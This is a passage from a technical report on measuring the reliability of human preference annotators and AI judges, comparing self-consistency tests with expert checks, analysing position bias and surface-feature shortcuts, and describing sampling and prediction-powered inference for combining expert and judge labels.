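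The figure of 6,500 depends heavily on the choice of $\bar c$. The 61–62% agreement between crowdworkers in BeaverTails would correspond to a signal strength of about 0.2, so the assumption is not absurd for safety data. But *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares trained expert annotators with an external group on 209 pairs, in subjects such as mathematics, logical reasoning and general knowledge. Excluding ties, the two groups agreed 77% of the time. Taken at face value, that implies a signal strength of at least 0.54, and about 700 expert checks would be enough.

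An expert can also reduce the number of checks by choosing which pairs to check. If one pair in five is clear-cut ($c = 1$) and the rest are toss-ups ($c = 0$), the average $c$ is again 0.2. When the expert checks only clear-cut pairs, a fully careful annotator matches every time, while one with $\eta = 0.8$ matches 90% of the time and has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 checks without a mismatch. The expert would have to read roughly 145 pairs to find those 29. These figures are much closer than 6,500 to Liu and colleagues' own best-case calculation, which assumes an inspector who knows how readers would split on each pair and gives between 100 and 500 checks on three of their four datasets. So the 6,500 checks are needed mostly because toss-ups and clear cases are given equal weight.

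### How often people contradict themselves

Liu and colleagues use a baseline of $\delta = 0.02$, which means that a careful annotator reverses 1% of verdicts, and test values up to 0.20. There is little evidence on the true value. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) argues that annotation projects should measure people's agreement with themselves as well as with each other. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that widely used preference datasets seldom have one person rate the same output twice.

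*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct measurement for preference pairs. Its participants compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers excluded the "slightly better" preferences when training and testing their reward model.

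If these participants were careful every time, 68% agreement means a $\delta$ of 0.64. There is good reason to expect a lower value in Liu and colleagues' setting, where duplicates sit in the same batch of work rather than three days apart. The participants here could also declare a tie, so someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. With only 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for agreement runs from 57% to 77%, even if they are treated as independent. But 77% agreement would still imply a $\delta$ of about 0.46, more than twice the highest value that Liu and colleagues tried.

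| Method and signal strength | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Agreement at η = 1 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats, δ = 0.02 (baseline of Liu and colleagues) | 0.892 | 0.990 | 50 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.20 (highest value they tested) | 0.820 | 0.900 | 200 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.64 (from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 0.644 | 0.680 | 1,900 |
| Expert checks, c̄ = 0.20 (assumed) | 0.580 | 0.600 | 6,500 |
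| Expert checks, c̄ = 0.54 (from *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*) | 0.716 | 0.770 | 700 |

All item counts are rounded and come from the normal approximation. The measured values come from different people judging different material, so the table cannot show which method is better on any particular dataset. It does show that the better method depends on two quantities that a company would have to measure for its own annotators and pairs.

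Ratings of single answers are similarly unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases where one annotator had scored nearly the same content more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with language models, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (19.9%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the share was 35.7%, but some of those prompts differed enough in meaning to justify different scores. For the three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 29% of the paired ratings were more than 15 points apart.

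Simple inattention doesn't seem to explain these contradictions, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. One PRISM annotator scored an identical exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such content gives people no basis for a preference, so people produce a number because the task requires one. They classified 25 of 44 large discrepancies on identical content this way, and another 14 as cases where several reasonable standards conflicted.

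The model uses a single value of $\delta$ for all pairs, but the gap between 73.9% and 58.6% suggests that people change their minds most on close calls. Readers also disagree with one another on close calls, and expert checks work badly there. If self-agreement falls on the same pairs as agreement with experts, repeated judgements will have the smallest advantage where Liu and colleagues expect the largest.

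The ideal of $\delta = 0$ has been described as an annotator who remembers their own preferences precisely. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that people do. In its experiment, 50 participants chose between AI-written texts, and four times each they were shown the text they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Thirty-nine participants missed all four swaps. This suggests that many of these preferences were weakly held, although missing a swap is not the same as choosing differently on a fresh comparison. Good memory would cause a different problem, because an annotator who guesses without reading either answer and then remembers the guess will still agree with themselves.

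People repeat their own judgements more consistently on some other tasks. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person who relabelled news articles by topic reached a Krippendorff's α of about 0.80, a measure that corrects for chance much as κ does. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators' first and second scores for the same images correlated at 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different annotators. Liu and colleagues' argument needs annotators to agree with themselves more than with each other, as they did here, though the gap is modest.

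People do not always agree with themselves more than with each other. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, including many on which they had originally disagreed. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.678 with each other, which was higher than the correlation between either person's new and original scores. They may have come to understand the scale more similarly. If so, some of the changes in their scores were improvements, and a company that paid them for consistency would have discouraged those changes.

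Separating carelessness from changes of mind requires a second kind of test item. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined repeated pairs with catch items, which are pairs of identical responses that an attentive annotator should rate as maximally similar. Annotators did so 46 times out of 48. A company could use catch items to estimate $\eta$ and then use the repeated pairs to estimate $\delta$. The estimate would be too high if people pay more attention to items that look odd. Catch items also require a known answer, which self-consistency was meant to make unnecessary.

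### Whether the advantage carries over to AI judges

Self-consistency beats expert checks in this model because the annotator's own settled preference lasts from the first judgement to the second. When an AI judge sees a pair in two separate conversations, only the model and the prompt stay the same, so its two verdicts are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Liu and colleagues do not consider this case, so this report extends their model in the following derivation.

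Let $q$ be the probability that the judge picks the first answer of a given pair. Two runs agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = \frac12 + 2\left(q-\frac12\right)^2.$$

Averaged over pairs, this is $(1+c)/2$ with

$$c_{\text{self}} = 4\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(q-\frac12\right)^2\right].$$

This value takes the place of $1-\delta$. For an expert who prefers the first answer with probability $p_e$, the earlier definition gives

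$$\bar c = 4\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(q-\frac12\right)\left(p_e-\frac12\right)\right].$$

If the expert has the same probabilities as the judge, $p_e = q$ and the two signal strengths are equal, so self-consistency loses its advantage. When the judge's probabilities on a pair are nearly even, its repeated judgements now disagree with each other just as they disagree with the expert. In the human model, the settled preference prevented this.

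An expert who is more decisive than the judge gives a stronger signal. Suppose the judge picks the better answer of every pair with probability 0.7 and the expert does so with probability 0.95. Then $c_{\text{self}}$ is 0.16 and $\bar c$ is 0.36, and the company would need fewer than a fifth as many expert checks as repeats. It would need fewer repeats than expert checks only if the expert were less decisive than the judge or often preferred the answer the judge tends to reject.

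Part of the advantage can survive if the judge's care also varies from run to run. The derivation above follows Liu and colleagues in treating the judge as either careful on both runs of an item or careless on both. If care is instead drawn independently on each run, the repeats agree at a rate of $(1+c\eta^2)/2$, which falls faster as $\eta$ drops below 1. With $c = 0.2$, distinguishing $\eta = 0.8$ from $\eta = 1$ would then take about 2,000 repeats, compared with 6,500 expert checks. This is a useful saving, but 2,000 is still far more than 50.

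To reach the baseline of $\delta = 0.02$, an AI judge would need a $q$ of about 0.995 on every pair, or 0.005 if it prefers the second answer. Some judges come close on some tasks. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) reports an α of 0.99 for a Llama model that labelled 1,000 texts twice. On the news topics, GPT-4o reached 0.93 and the human annotator reached 0.80.

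Other judges are much less stable. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several judges three times on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chat models. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. When three verdicts are not unanimous, at most one of the three pairs can match, so two runs agreed at most 74% of the time. For a choice between two answers, that would be a signal strength of no more than 0.48. On a different benchmark, extending the test to five runs did not noticeably change the judges' reliability. This is consistent with independent draws, because further runs measure $q$ more precisely without changing it.

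These differences don't necessarily reflect how carefully the judges read, because a lower temperature also raises $c_{\text{self}}$. At temperature 0 the formula would give a very small number of repeats, even though a deterministic judge would agree with itself however carelessly it read.

The formula fails here because Liu and colleagues assume that careless annotators guess at random. A careless AI judge may instead follow a shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer, and follow it every time. Let $a_1$ be the agreement rate on items that a judge handles with care and $a_0$ the rate on the others. The overall rate is

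$$a_0 + (a_1 - a_0)\eta.$$

When the shortcut is random guessing, $a_0$ is ½, so more care always means more agreement. But suppose the shortcut gives the same verdict on 98% of repeats and careful reading on 90%, because weighing several criteria leaves more room for variation. A fully careful judge would then agree with itself 90% of the time, and a less careful one with $\eta = 0.8$ would do so 91.6% of the time. A company that chose the more consistent judge would pick the worse one, and more repeats would make it more confident in that choice.

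A developer can roughly estimate $a_0$ by making careful judgement impossible, for example by hiding the user's prompt from the judge and showing it only the two answers. If the judge's agreement with itself barely drops, its agreement rate on items that include the prompt is not evidence that it uses the prompt.

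## Checking whether a consistent judge is also a correct one

Self-consistency is easy to measure because nobody has to know which answer is better. For the same reason, it cannot replace a comparison with human labels. Researchers who have made that comparison seem to disagree. Feng and colleagues found that more consistent judges make fewer mistakes, while others found judges that almost always repeat their verdicts but are often wrong.

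Most of the conflict disappears if one considers three possible uses of consistency separately. A developer can use it to rank judges fairly well, provided they swap the order of the answers. They can also use it to flag doubtful items for some judges but not for others. They can't use it to certify that a judge is accurate.

### Ranking judges by consistency

Feng and colleagues ranked thirteen judges by inconsistency and again by error rate on labelled benchmarks. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. One benchmark was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where each pair has a correct answer and a wrong one written to look appealing. The judges' position flip rates (IPI) had a correlation of 0.80 with their error rates on this benchmark and 0.89 with error rates on RewardBench 2. TOV, the measure of contradictory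 rankings, gave almost the same figures (0.79 and 0.88).

They also argue that TOV gives a minimum number of mistakes. If the true qualities of six answers form a ranking, then verdicts that fit no ranking must include errors. On the hard questions, Gemini-2.5-Pro's TOV of 4.08 out of 30 verdicts means at least about 14% of its verdicts were wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the minimum is 30%. TOV doesn't give a maximum, because a judge that ranks the six answers exactly backwards has a TOV of zero and gets every verdict wrong.

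With only thirteen models, the correlations are imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is 0.45 to 0.94 for LLMBar and 0.67 to 0.97 for RewardBench 2, so a real relationship is likely, but it could be moderate or very strong. Nine of the models also come from three families (Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek), so the sample provides less independent evidence than thirteen unrelated models would.

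The RewardBench 2 result is also weaker because Feng and colleagues measured errors on the same questions they used to measure consistency (599 of those 650 questions have RewardBench 2 labels). If these questions are hard for a model, it will probably be both inconsistent and wrong on them. LLMBar is a separate test, so its figure of 0.80 is a better guide to how well consistency on one set of questions predicts accuracy on another.

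*Reliability without Validity* allows a larger comparison. It covers 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgements, all at temperature 0. For 17 of the judges it gives both test-retest agreement and the position flip rate, on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 human comparisons of open-ended answers, and JudgeBench has 350 items labelled for objective correctness. Ranking the 17 judges by each consistency measure, and again by their κ with the benchmark's labels, gives these Spearman correlations:

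| Benchmark | Few flips when the order changes | High test-retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| MT-Bench | 0.83 | 0.02 |

A judge's consistency when the answer order is swapped predicts its accuracy about as well as Feng and colleagues found, but its consistency when the same prompt is repeated predicts accuracy poorly or not at all. For example, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost identical test-retest agreement on JudgeBench (0.979 and 0.978). But Qwen changed its verdict on 37% of items when the order changed and had a κ of 0.29, while Gemini changed 2% and had a κ of 0.84.

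Swapping the order of the answers is a better check on correctness than repeating an identical run at temperature 0, which will usually repeat any mistake. If one answer in each pair is better, a judge that picks a different winner in each order must be wrong in one of them, so a flip rate of 38% means that at least 19% of the verdicts are wrong.

The main finding of *Reliability without Validity* is that a judge can have test-retest agreement above 0.95 and still have strong position bias. The paper measures this bias as how far the share of verdicts for the first answer is from 50%. The bias was 19 points for Qwen 3 8B and 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two judges with the highest test-retest agreement on MT-Bench. Six other judges also scored above 0.95 on MT-Bench without such a strong bias. The combination is therefore atypical but common enough that a developer shouldn't rely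 on a test-retest score alone.

The flip rate separates strong judges from weak ones better than it ranks similar ones. Among the nine judges in the middle of the JudgeBench ranking, with κ between 0.54 and 0.72, its correlation with accuracy drops to 0.57. A judge's flip rate also depends on the material. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the lower flip rates on MT-Bench (8%), but on JudgeBench it flipped on 25% of items and had the lowest κ of the 17 judges. A developer should therefore measure consistency on the kind of pairs the judge will label.

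A different kind of consistency can reverse the ranking. Feng and colleagues had each judge score the answers one at a time, then checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the direct comparison. On the hard questions, Llama-3.1-8B ranked third of thirteen on this test and Gemini-2.5-Pro ranked eighth, although Llama had the highest flip rate and Gemini the lowest. Across all thirteen models, the correlation between the two consistency rankings is about −0.3. With so few models this could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that consistency is a single quality that good judges have more of.

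### Judges that are consistently wrong

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with people. Each model scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers. LLaMA gave exactly the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so on 92.3%. But LLaMA's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human score, slightly lower than Qwen's 0.340. LLaMA's scores were also further from the human scores, by 28 points on average compared with 19 for Qwen.

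Both judges were too lenient, LLaMA by 23 points and Qwen by 10. Equal leniency towards every answer would not affect a comparison of two answers, because it would raise both scores by the same amount. The low correlations are more serious because they mean the judges often ranked answers in the wrong order. LLaMA's scores for mathematics answers barely correlated with the human scores (0.026).

The test is unusual because GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, wrote all the answers. If most were bad, a judge would have few real differences to detect, and that alone would lower the correlation. But the people clearly saw differences, as the average correlation between pairs of them was 0.967. Tiwari's results are good evidence that a judge can be highly repeatable and inaccurate, but they can't show how often this happens because they cover only two old judges and one weak source of answers.

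Even perfect consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate. A judge that always prefers the longer answer picks the same answer when the order is swapped and never produces a cycle, so it gets a perfect score on every measure of agreement between its own pairwise verdicts. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that the preferred answer is the longer one in 40.3% of pairs on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, so this judge would do worse there than a coin toss. A judge that always prefers the shorter answer would be just as consistent and would be right 59.7% of the time.

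The same argument applies to any judge. Suppose someone reverses all of a judge's verdicts, so that A wins wherever B won before. The agreement rate, the flip rate, TOV and the number of cycles all stay the same. But accuracy on pairs without ties changes from $a$ to $1-a$, and detecting that change requires labels.

Real judges don't seem to follow the length rule this crudely. *Reliability without Validity* found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. It used one rubric and one benchmark, though, and a judge can follow other shortcuts that are harder to notice.

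*A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that a judge can also be consistent because it misses changes in quality. The researchers edited scientific claims to go further than the evidence, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins or by deleting a "may". Other edits changed only the formatting, register or word order. Three people decided which edits changed what a claim asserted. Seven AI judges graded the claims, and the researchers set each judge's threshold so that its verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the harmless edits.

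Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge, detecting 56% of the real changes. On average, the judges detected 44.5% of the edits that widened a claim with a stronger quantifier, but only 21% of those that removed a hedge. The two judges that were steadiest on the harmless edits detected the fewest real changes, 17% and 9%. Coarse grading may explain part of this, since it makes a judge both steadier and less sensitive. The judges also graded single claims, so the figures don't transfer directly to preference pairs. Still, a judge that can't detect overclaiming will repeat its verdict whether or not an answer overclaims.

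### Surface features in the benchmark labels

Benchmarks can also reward a judge for the wrong reasons. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* trained simple predictors that saw only surface features of the two answers, such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters. They had no way to tell whether an answer was right. On pairs they had not seen before, they picked the preferred answer this often:

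| Benchmark | Labels matched from surface features alone |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

On MT-Bench, the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* matched between 79% and 85% of the human votes that were not ties. That is 29 to 35 points better than guessing, which would match 50%, but only about 11 to 18 points better than a predictor that doesn't understand the answers. On the original RewardBench, the judges reached 83% to 96%, so surface features can't explain most of their success there.

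A predictable label isn't necessarily wrong, because longer or better formatted answers may be more useful. The predictors also learned patterns specific to each dataset, and they did much worse in the two cases where the researchers could train them on one dataset and test them on another. An AI judge that has never seen a benchmark's labels would not automatically pick up those patterns, but a reward model trained on similar labels might.

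RM-Bench does best because it includes every answer in three styles, which makes style a poor guide to the label. Other benchmarks could do the same. Developers who use an existing benchmark can at least report the accuracy of a surface-only predictor alongside the judge's.

### Flagging doubtful items

Agreement can still be useful within a single judge's output. If a judge is more consistent when it is right than when it is wrong, its split votes will show which items experts should check.

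Suppose a judge picks the better answer with probability 0.9 on 70% of the pairs and with probability 0.2 on the remaining 30%, where something misleads it. One verdict is right with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69.$$

A majority of five independent votes is right 99.1% of the time on the easy pairs and 5.8% of the time on the misleading ones. Overall accuracy is therefore

$$0.7 \times 0.991 + 0.3 \times 0.058 = 0.71.$$

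Using five times as many judgements raises accuracy by only two percentage points, because voting corrects occasional slips on the easy pairs but makes mistakes on the misleading pairs more likely. With many more votes, accuracy would fall back towards 70%, because the judge would get nearly all the easy pairs right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

The split of the votes is much more informative:

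| Vote | Share of pairs | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 51% | 81% |
| 4–1 | 35% | 65% |
| 3–2 | 13% | 50% |

An expert who reviews the 3–2 pairs will find mistakes in half of them, compared with 19% of the unanimous pairs. But a company that accepted all the unanimous verdicts as correct would miss the errors among them, nearly all of which are on the misleading pairs.

If the judge in the example is instead right only 5% of the time on the misleading pairs, a single verdict is right 64.5% of the time and a unanimous vote 64.0% of the time. Unanimity is no longer a sign of accuracy because the judge repeats its mistakes so consistently. The problem is worse at temperature 0, where identical runs are nearly always unanimous. Collecting votes with the two responses in both orders helps if position causes the mistakes, but not if length does.

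A developer cannot tell from the votes alone how often unanimous verdicts are wrong. A high share of unanimous votes may mean that the pairs are easy or that the judge is following a shortcut. To find out, the developer has to compare the judge's accuracy at different levels of agreement, which requires expert labels.

### Drawing and using an expert sample

A cheap consistency test can rule out an unstable judge before any expert spends time on it. Choi and colleagues compare a judge with people only after it has given stable results across small changes to the prompt. Feng and colleagues estimate that their full consistency test of 19,500 judgements costs less than $7 with an inexpensive model.

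Testing consistency first can reject a useful judge whose mistakes are only random noise. If a judge picks the better answer with probability 0.7 on every pair, two independent verdicts on the same pair agree only 58% of the time, but the majority of 21 such verdicts is right 97% of the time. A developer who plans to use majority votes should test the consistency and accuracy of the majority verdict as well as of single verdicts.

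The expert check starts with a random sample of the pairs that the judge will label in practice, because a convenient set of old or especially clear pairs would give the wrong accuracy. Experts label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, because seeing them would tend to inflate the experts' agreement with the judge. The judge labels the same pairs several times in both orders. The developer then plots the share of majority verdicts that match the expert label at each level of the judge's agreement with itself. If that share rises with self-agreement, split votes are a useful warning, but if it stays flat, self-agreement is little help in deciding which verdicts to trust.

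The number of labels depends on how precise the accuracy estimate has to be. For an expected accuracy $p$ and a margin of error $E$ at 95% confidence, the standard formula is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 246 labels. A margin of 3 points would require 683. Feng and colleagues' graduate students took an average of 10.4 minutes per hard comparison, so 246 labels would take one person about 43 hours.

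These 246 labels give an overall accuracy, but they are too few for a precise plot. In the voting example, about 126 of them would fall on unanimous pairs and only 33 on 3–2 pairs, where the margin of error would be 17 points. The developer could instead draw 82 pairs at random from each level of agreement. That reduces the margin for the 3–2 pairs to 11 points. To get the overall accuracy, the developer weights each level's accuracy by its share of all pairs:

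$$\hat a = \sum_k w_k\,\hat a_k.$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of pairs at level $k$ and $\hat a_k$ is the accuracy measured at that level. The margin for the overall figure rises only slightly, from 5.7 to 5.9 points.

The formula assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. If the sample has several pairs from each question, one misunderstood question can produce several errors. With three pairs per question and a correlation of 0.3 between errors on the same question, the required number is multiplied by $1 + 2 \times 0.3 = 1.6$, to about 390. Zhu found errors of this kind in the checklist study, where 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. Taking one pair from each question avoids much of the problem.

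Zhu also recommends reporting the direction of the errors. In that study the judge accepted 10.4% of the elements that were missing from an answer, but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. A single error rate of 4.72% does not show this difference. For preference pairs, a developer could report accuracy separately for pairs where the expert preferred the longer answer and pairs where the expert preferred the shorter one. A judge that follows the length rule would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

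Agreement figures can differ because of how they handle ties. *Reliability without Validity* reports that raw agreement on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 points higher than κ, and attributes the gap to chance agreement. But if chance agreement is one-third, as the paper assumes, a raw agreement of 85% would give a κ of 0.78, while the reported κ values are around 0.48. The raw figures leave out the pairs that people called a tie, and κ seems to include them, which probably explains much of the gap. A developer should compute both figures on the same pairs.

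### How far to trust the expert labels

The experts' own labels are also imperfect. Feng and colleagues tested 20 graduate students, who had a flip rate of 14.5% and a TOV score of 2.24 on easy comparisons, and 33.2% and 6.52 on hard ones. They conclude that human labels are an unreliable standard for testing judges. But different students saw the two orders, so these figures reflect disagreement between people, and each student's own preferences could have been completely stable. Pooling several people's rankings can also produce cycles that appear in no individual's ranking, and flips account for only 76% of the students' TOV on hard questions, compared with at least 89% for the AI judges.

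Disagreement of this size does affect how one should read a judge's score. Suppose each pair has a better answer, the expert finds it 90% of the time and the judge 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will then agree on

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

of the pairs, and even a perfect judge would reach only 90%. The measured figure is too low in this case. If the judge and the expert share a bias, for example towards confident answers, it can be too high. Having two experts label part of the sample independently shows how much they disagree, although it won't reveal a bias that both experts share.

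### Combining a few expert labels with many from the judge

A developer often wants to know an average, such as the percentage of the time experts would prefer a new model's answers to an old model's. A small sample of expert labels gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate. An AI judge can label thousands of pairs, but its average may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in 2023, uses the expert labels to measure the judge's bias and subtract it from the judge's average.

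Let $f_i$ be 1 if the judge prefers the new model on pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_j$ be the expert's verdict in the same form. With $N$ pairs that only the judge has labelled and $n$ that both have labelled, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j).$$

The second term corrects for the judge's bias. Suppose the judge prefers the new model on 62% of 10,000 pairs. On a separate random sample of 250 pairs, the judge prefers it 150 times (60%) and the experts 130 times (52%). The judge's rate is 8 points higher than the experts', so the corrected estimate is 62% minus 8 points, or 54%.

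The variance of the estimate is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-f)}{n}.$$

The first part is tiny because $N$ is large, so precision depends mainly on how often the judge and the experts differ. If they differ on 50 of the 250 pairs, the margin of error is 5.5 points, compared with 6.2 for the expert labels alone. Reaching 5.5 points without the judge would take about 313 expert labels, so the 10,000 judge verdicts reduce the number needed by 63. If the judge and the experts differed on only 5% of pairs, the margin would be 2.9 points, the same as with 1,100 expert labels and no judge.

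A poor judge can make this basic estimate less precise than one based on the expert labels alone. When experts prefer each model about equally often, this happens if the judge matches them on less than roughly 75% of pairs. A refined version avoids the problem by multiplying every $f$ by a weight $\lambda$, chosen to minimize the variance. In the example above, the best weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 53% with a margin of 5.0 points.

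Repeated judgements can also help here. Instead of 0 or 1, $f_i$ can be the share of votes for the new model, so that a 3–2 vote counts for less than a unanimous one. This brings $f$ closer to the experts' verdicts and narrows the margin of error if split votes mark doubtful pairs. If they don't, the estimate is less precise, but the correction still removes the bias. With a judge that always prefers the longer answer, $\lambda$ would be near zero wherever length is unrelated to quality, and the result would depend almost entirely on the experts' verdicts.

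The correction is valid only if the expert-labelled pairs are a random sample from the same pool, and the judge and its prompt stay the same throughout. A company that sent its experts only the pairs on which the judge's votes were split would measure the judge's bias on unusually difficult pairs and apply it to every pair. The method also corrects only the average, so the 10,000 individual labels still contain all of the judge's mistakes.

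## What tests on safety preference data show

Of the four preference datasets Liu and colleagues use, repeated judgements have the largest advantage over expert checks on PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset by Ji and colleagues that includes the bribery example. But this comparison is a simulation. Nobody labelled any item twice, and Liu and colleagues assumed the value of δ and did not test an AI judge. Other researchers have tested AI judges on safety data with human labels, and their results are less encouraging.

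### The dataset and its labels

Language models wrote most of PKU-SafeRLHF. Alpaca3-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3, produced 63.6% of the prompts, and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored produced another 14.0%. Ji and colleagues gave these models a severity scale, some examples and a safety guideline to violate, and asked for prompts whose harm ranged from minor to severe, so the prompts are much more provocative than ordinary user requests. Three smaller Alpaca models wrote the answers.

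The 28 annotators, working with GPT-4, marked each answer as safe or unsafe and sorted unsafe answers into 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. They also compared the two answers to each prompt separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. A parallel set of labels gives one overall preference per pair. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) counts 83,400 entries in the dataset. This is exactly half of the 166,800 comparisons that Ji and colleagues report, so the larger figure probably counts each pair twice.

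Separate labels seem to help in training. Ji and colleagues trained three Alpaca models on separate labels and on overall preferences, and compared them with the untrained versions. On harmlessness, the trained Alpaca2 won 94.0% of comparisons with separate labels and 88.6% with overall preferences. For Alpaca1 the difference was tiny (86.5% against 86.1%). The training algorithm also differed between the two conditions, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

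### Which preferences the simulation uses

To calculate how many expert checks a company needs, Liu and colleagues needed to know what share of careful readers would prefer each answer in a pair. No dataset had enough readers per pair to measure this, so they estimated it. For PKU-SafeRLHF they used the scores of an existing reward model, beaver-7b-v1.0-reward. According to *Beaver's Reward Model*, a description published by its developers, PKU-Alignment, this model is meant to make a language model more helpful. The same developers offer a separate model for harm. The scores in the simulation therefore measure helpfulness on dangerous prompts, and are weak evidence of how readers would split on which answer is more harmful.

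Reward models are often overconfident, so Liu and colleagues calibrated the scores on half of the data. They sorted the pairs by predicted probability into 30 bins of equal size and replaced each prediction with the share of pairs in that bin whose label favoured the first answer:

$$\hat p_b = \frac{1}{|B_b|}\sum_{i \in B_b} Z_i,$$

where $B_b$ is the set of pairs in bin $b$ and $Z_i$ is 1 if the label on pair $i$ favours the first answer. Their description doesn't specify whether these were the helpfulness or the harmlessness labels.

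After calibration, most PKU probabilities were close to ½, and Liu and colleagues conclude that most of these pairs are close calls. But the probabilities could also be near ½ because the reward model is bad at judging clear pairs. Suppose all careful readers agree on every pair, and the reward model scores the better answer higher only 60% of the time, however confident it is. Every calibrated probability would then be about 0.6 or 0.4, although no pair is ambiguous. Calibration corrects overconfidence, but it cannot distinguish an ambiguous pair from one that the reward model judges poorly.

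The reward model may be unreliable on this dataset. If its probabilities are well calibrated, the average probability it gives to the answer it favours equals its accuracy, so values mostly near ½ imply that it was often little better than chance at predicting the labels. Yet Dai and colleagues' helpfulness reward models were 74–78% accurate on their own test pairs. The upload history of PKU-Alignment's *beaver-7b-v1.0-reward* (2023) begins nine months before Meta released Llama 3, so the model cannot have learned from the answers that a Llama 3 derivative wrote for the later dataset. If Liu and colleagues calibrated its helpfulness scores against harmlessness labels, that would also push the probabilities towards ½.

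Preferences looked mostly clear on Skywork, a curated collection of 77,000 pairs, but the reward model that scored the pairs comes from the same project as the dataset. If its developers trained it on these pairs, it could have memorized many of the labels, which would make the preferences look clearer than they are.

For the other two datasets, Liu and colleagues calculated probabilities directly from existing ratings. People had rated the 37,000 HelpSteer samples on five attributes, and GPT-4 had rated the UltraFeedback answers on four. For UltraFeedback, the simulation therefore uses an AI judge's scores in place of human preferences, but nobody asked GPT-4 to score the same answer twice.

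### Expert checks and repeats in the simulation

From these probabilities, Liu and colleagues derive a minimum error for any possible expert check. Suppose the company wants to tell an annotator with commitment level $\eta_0$ from one with $\eta_1$. The chance of passing the first and the chance of failing the second add up to at least

$$\frac12 e^{-nD}, \qquad D = \mathbb{E}\left[a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}\right],$$

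where $a = \frac12 + \eta_0(p-\frac12)$ and $b = \frac12 + \eta_1(p-\frac12)$ are the probabilities that each annotator picks the first answer, $n$ is the number of checks, and the average runs over all pairs. When $p$ is near ½, $a$ and $b$ are almost equal, $D$ is tiny, and each check says little about the annotator.

Liu and colleagues find that the minimum falls to a reasonable level after 100 to 500 checks on PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and after far fewer on Skywork. An annotator might label 1,000 pairs a week, and a company that had to check several hundred of them could almost as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

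Assuming every pair has the same $p$ makes it easier to see where these numbers come from. The table compares $\eta_0 = 0.8$ with $\eta_1 = 1$ and allows a combined error of 10%. The last column gives the number of checks for an actual test, in which an inspector knows the more popular answer to every pair and counts how often the annotator picks it.

| Share of careful readers who prefer the more popular answer | Minimum number of checks from the formula | Checks needed in an actual test |
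|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,940 | 6,500 |
| 70% | 430 | 1,470 |
| 80% | 150 | 530 |
| 90% | 55 | 200 |

If the PKU probabilities are right, 100 to 500 checks is an optimistic estimate, and a real inspector would need several times as many. But if the probabilities are too close to ½, the estimate is too pessimistic about experts.

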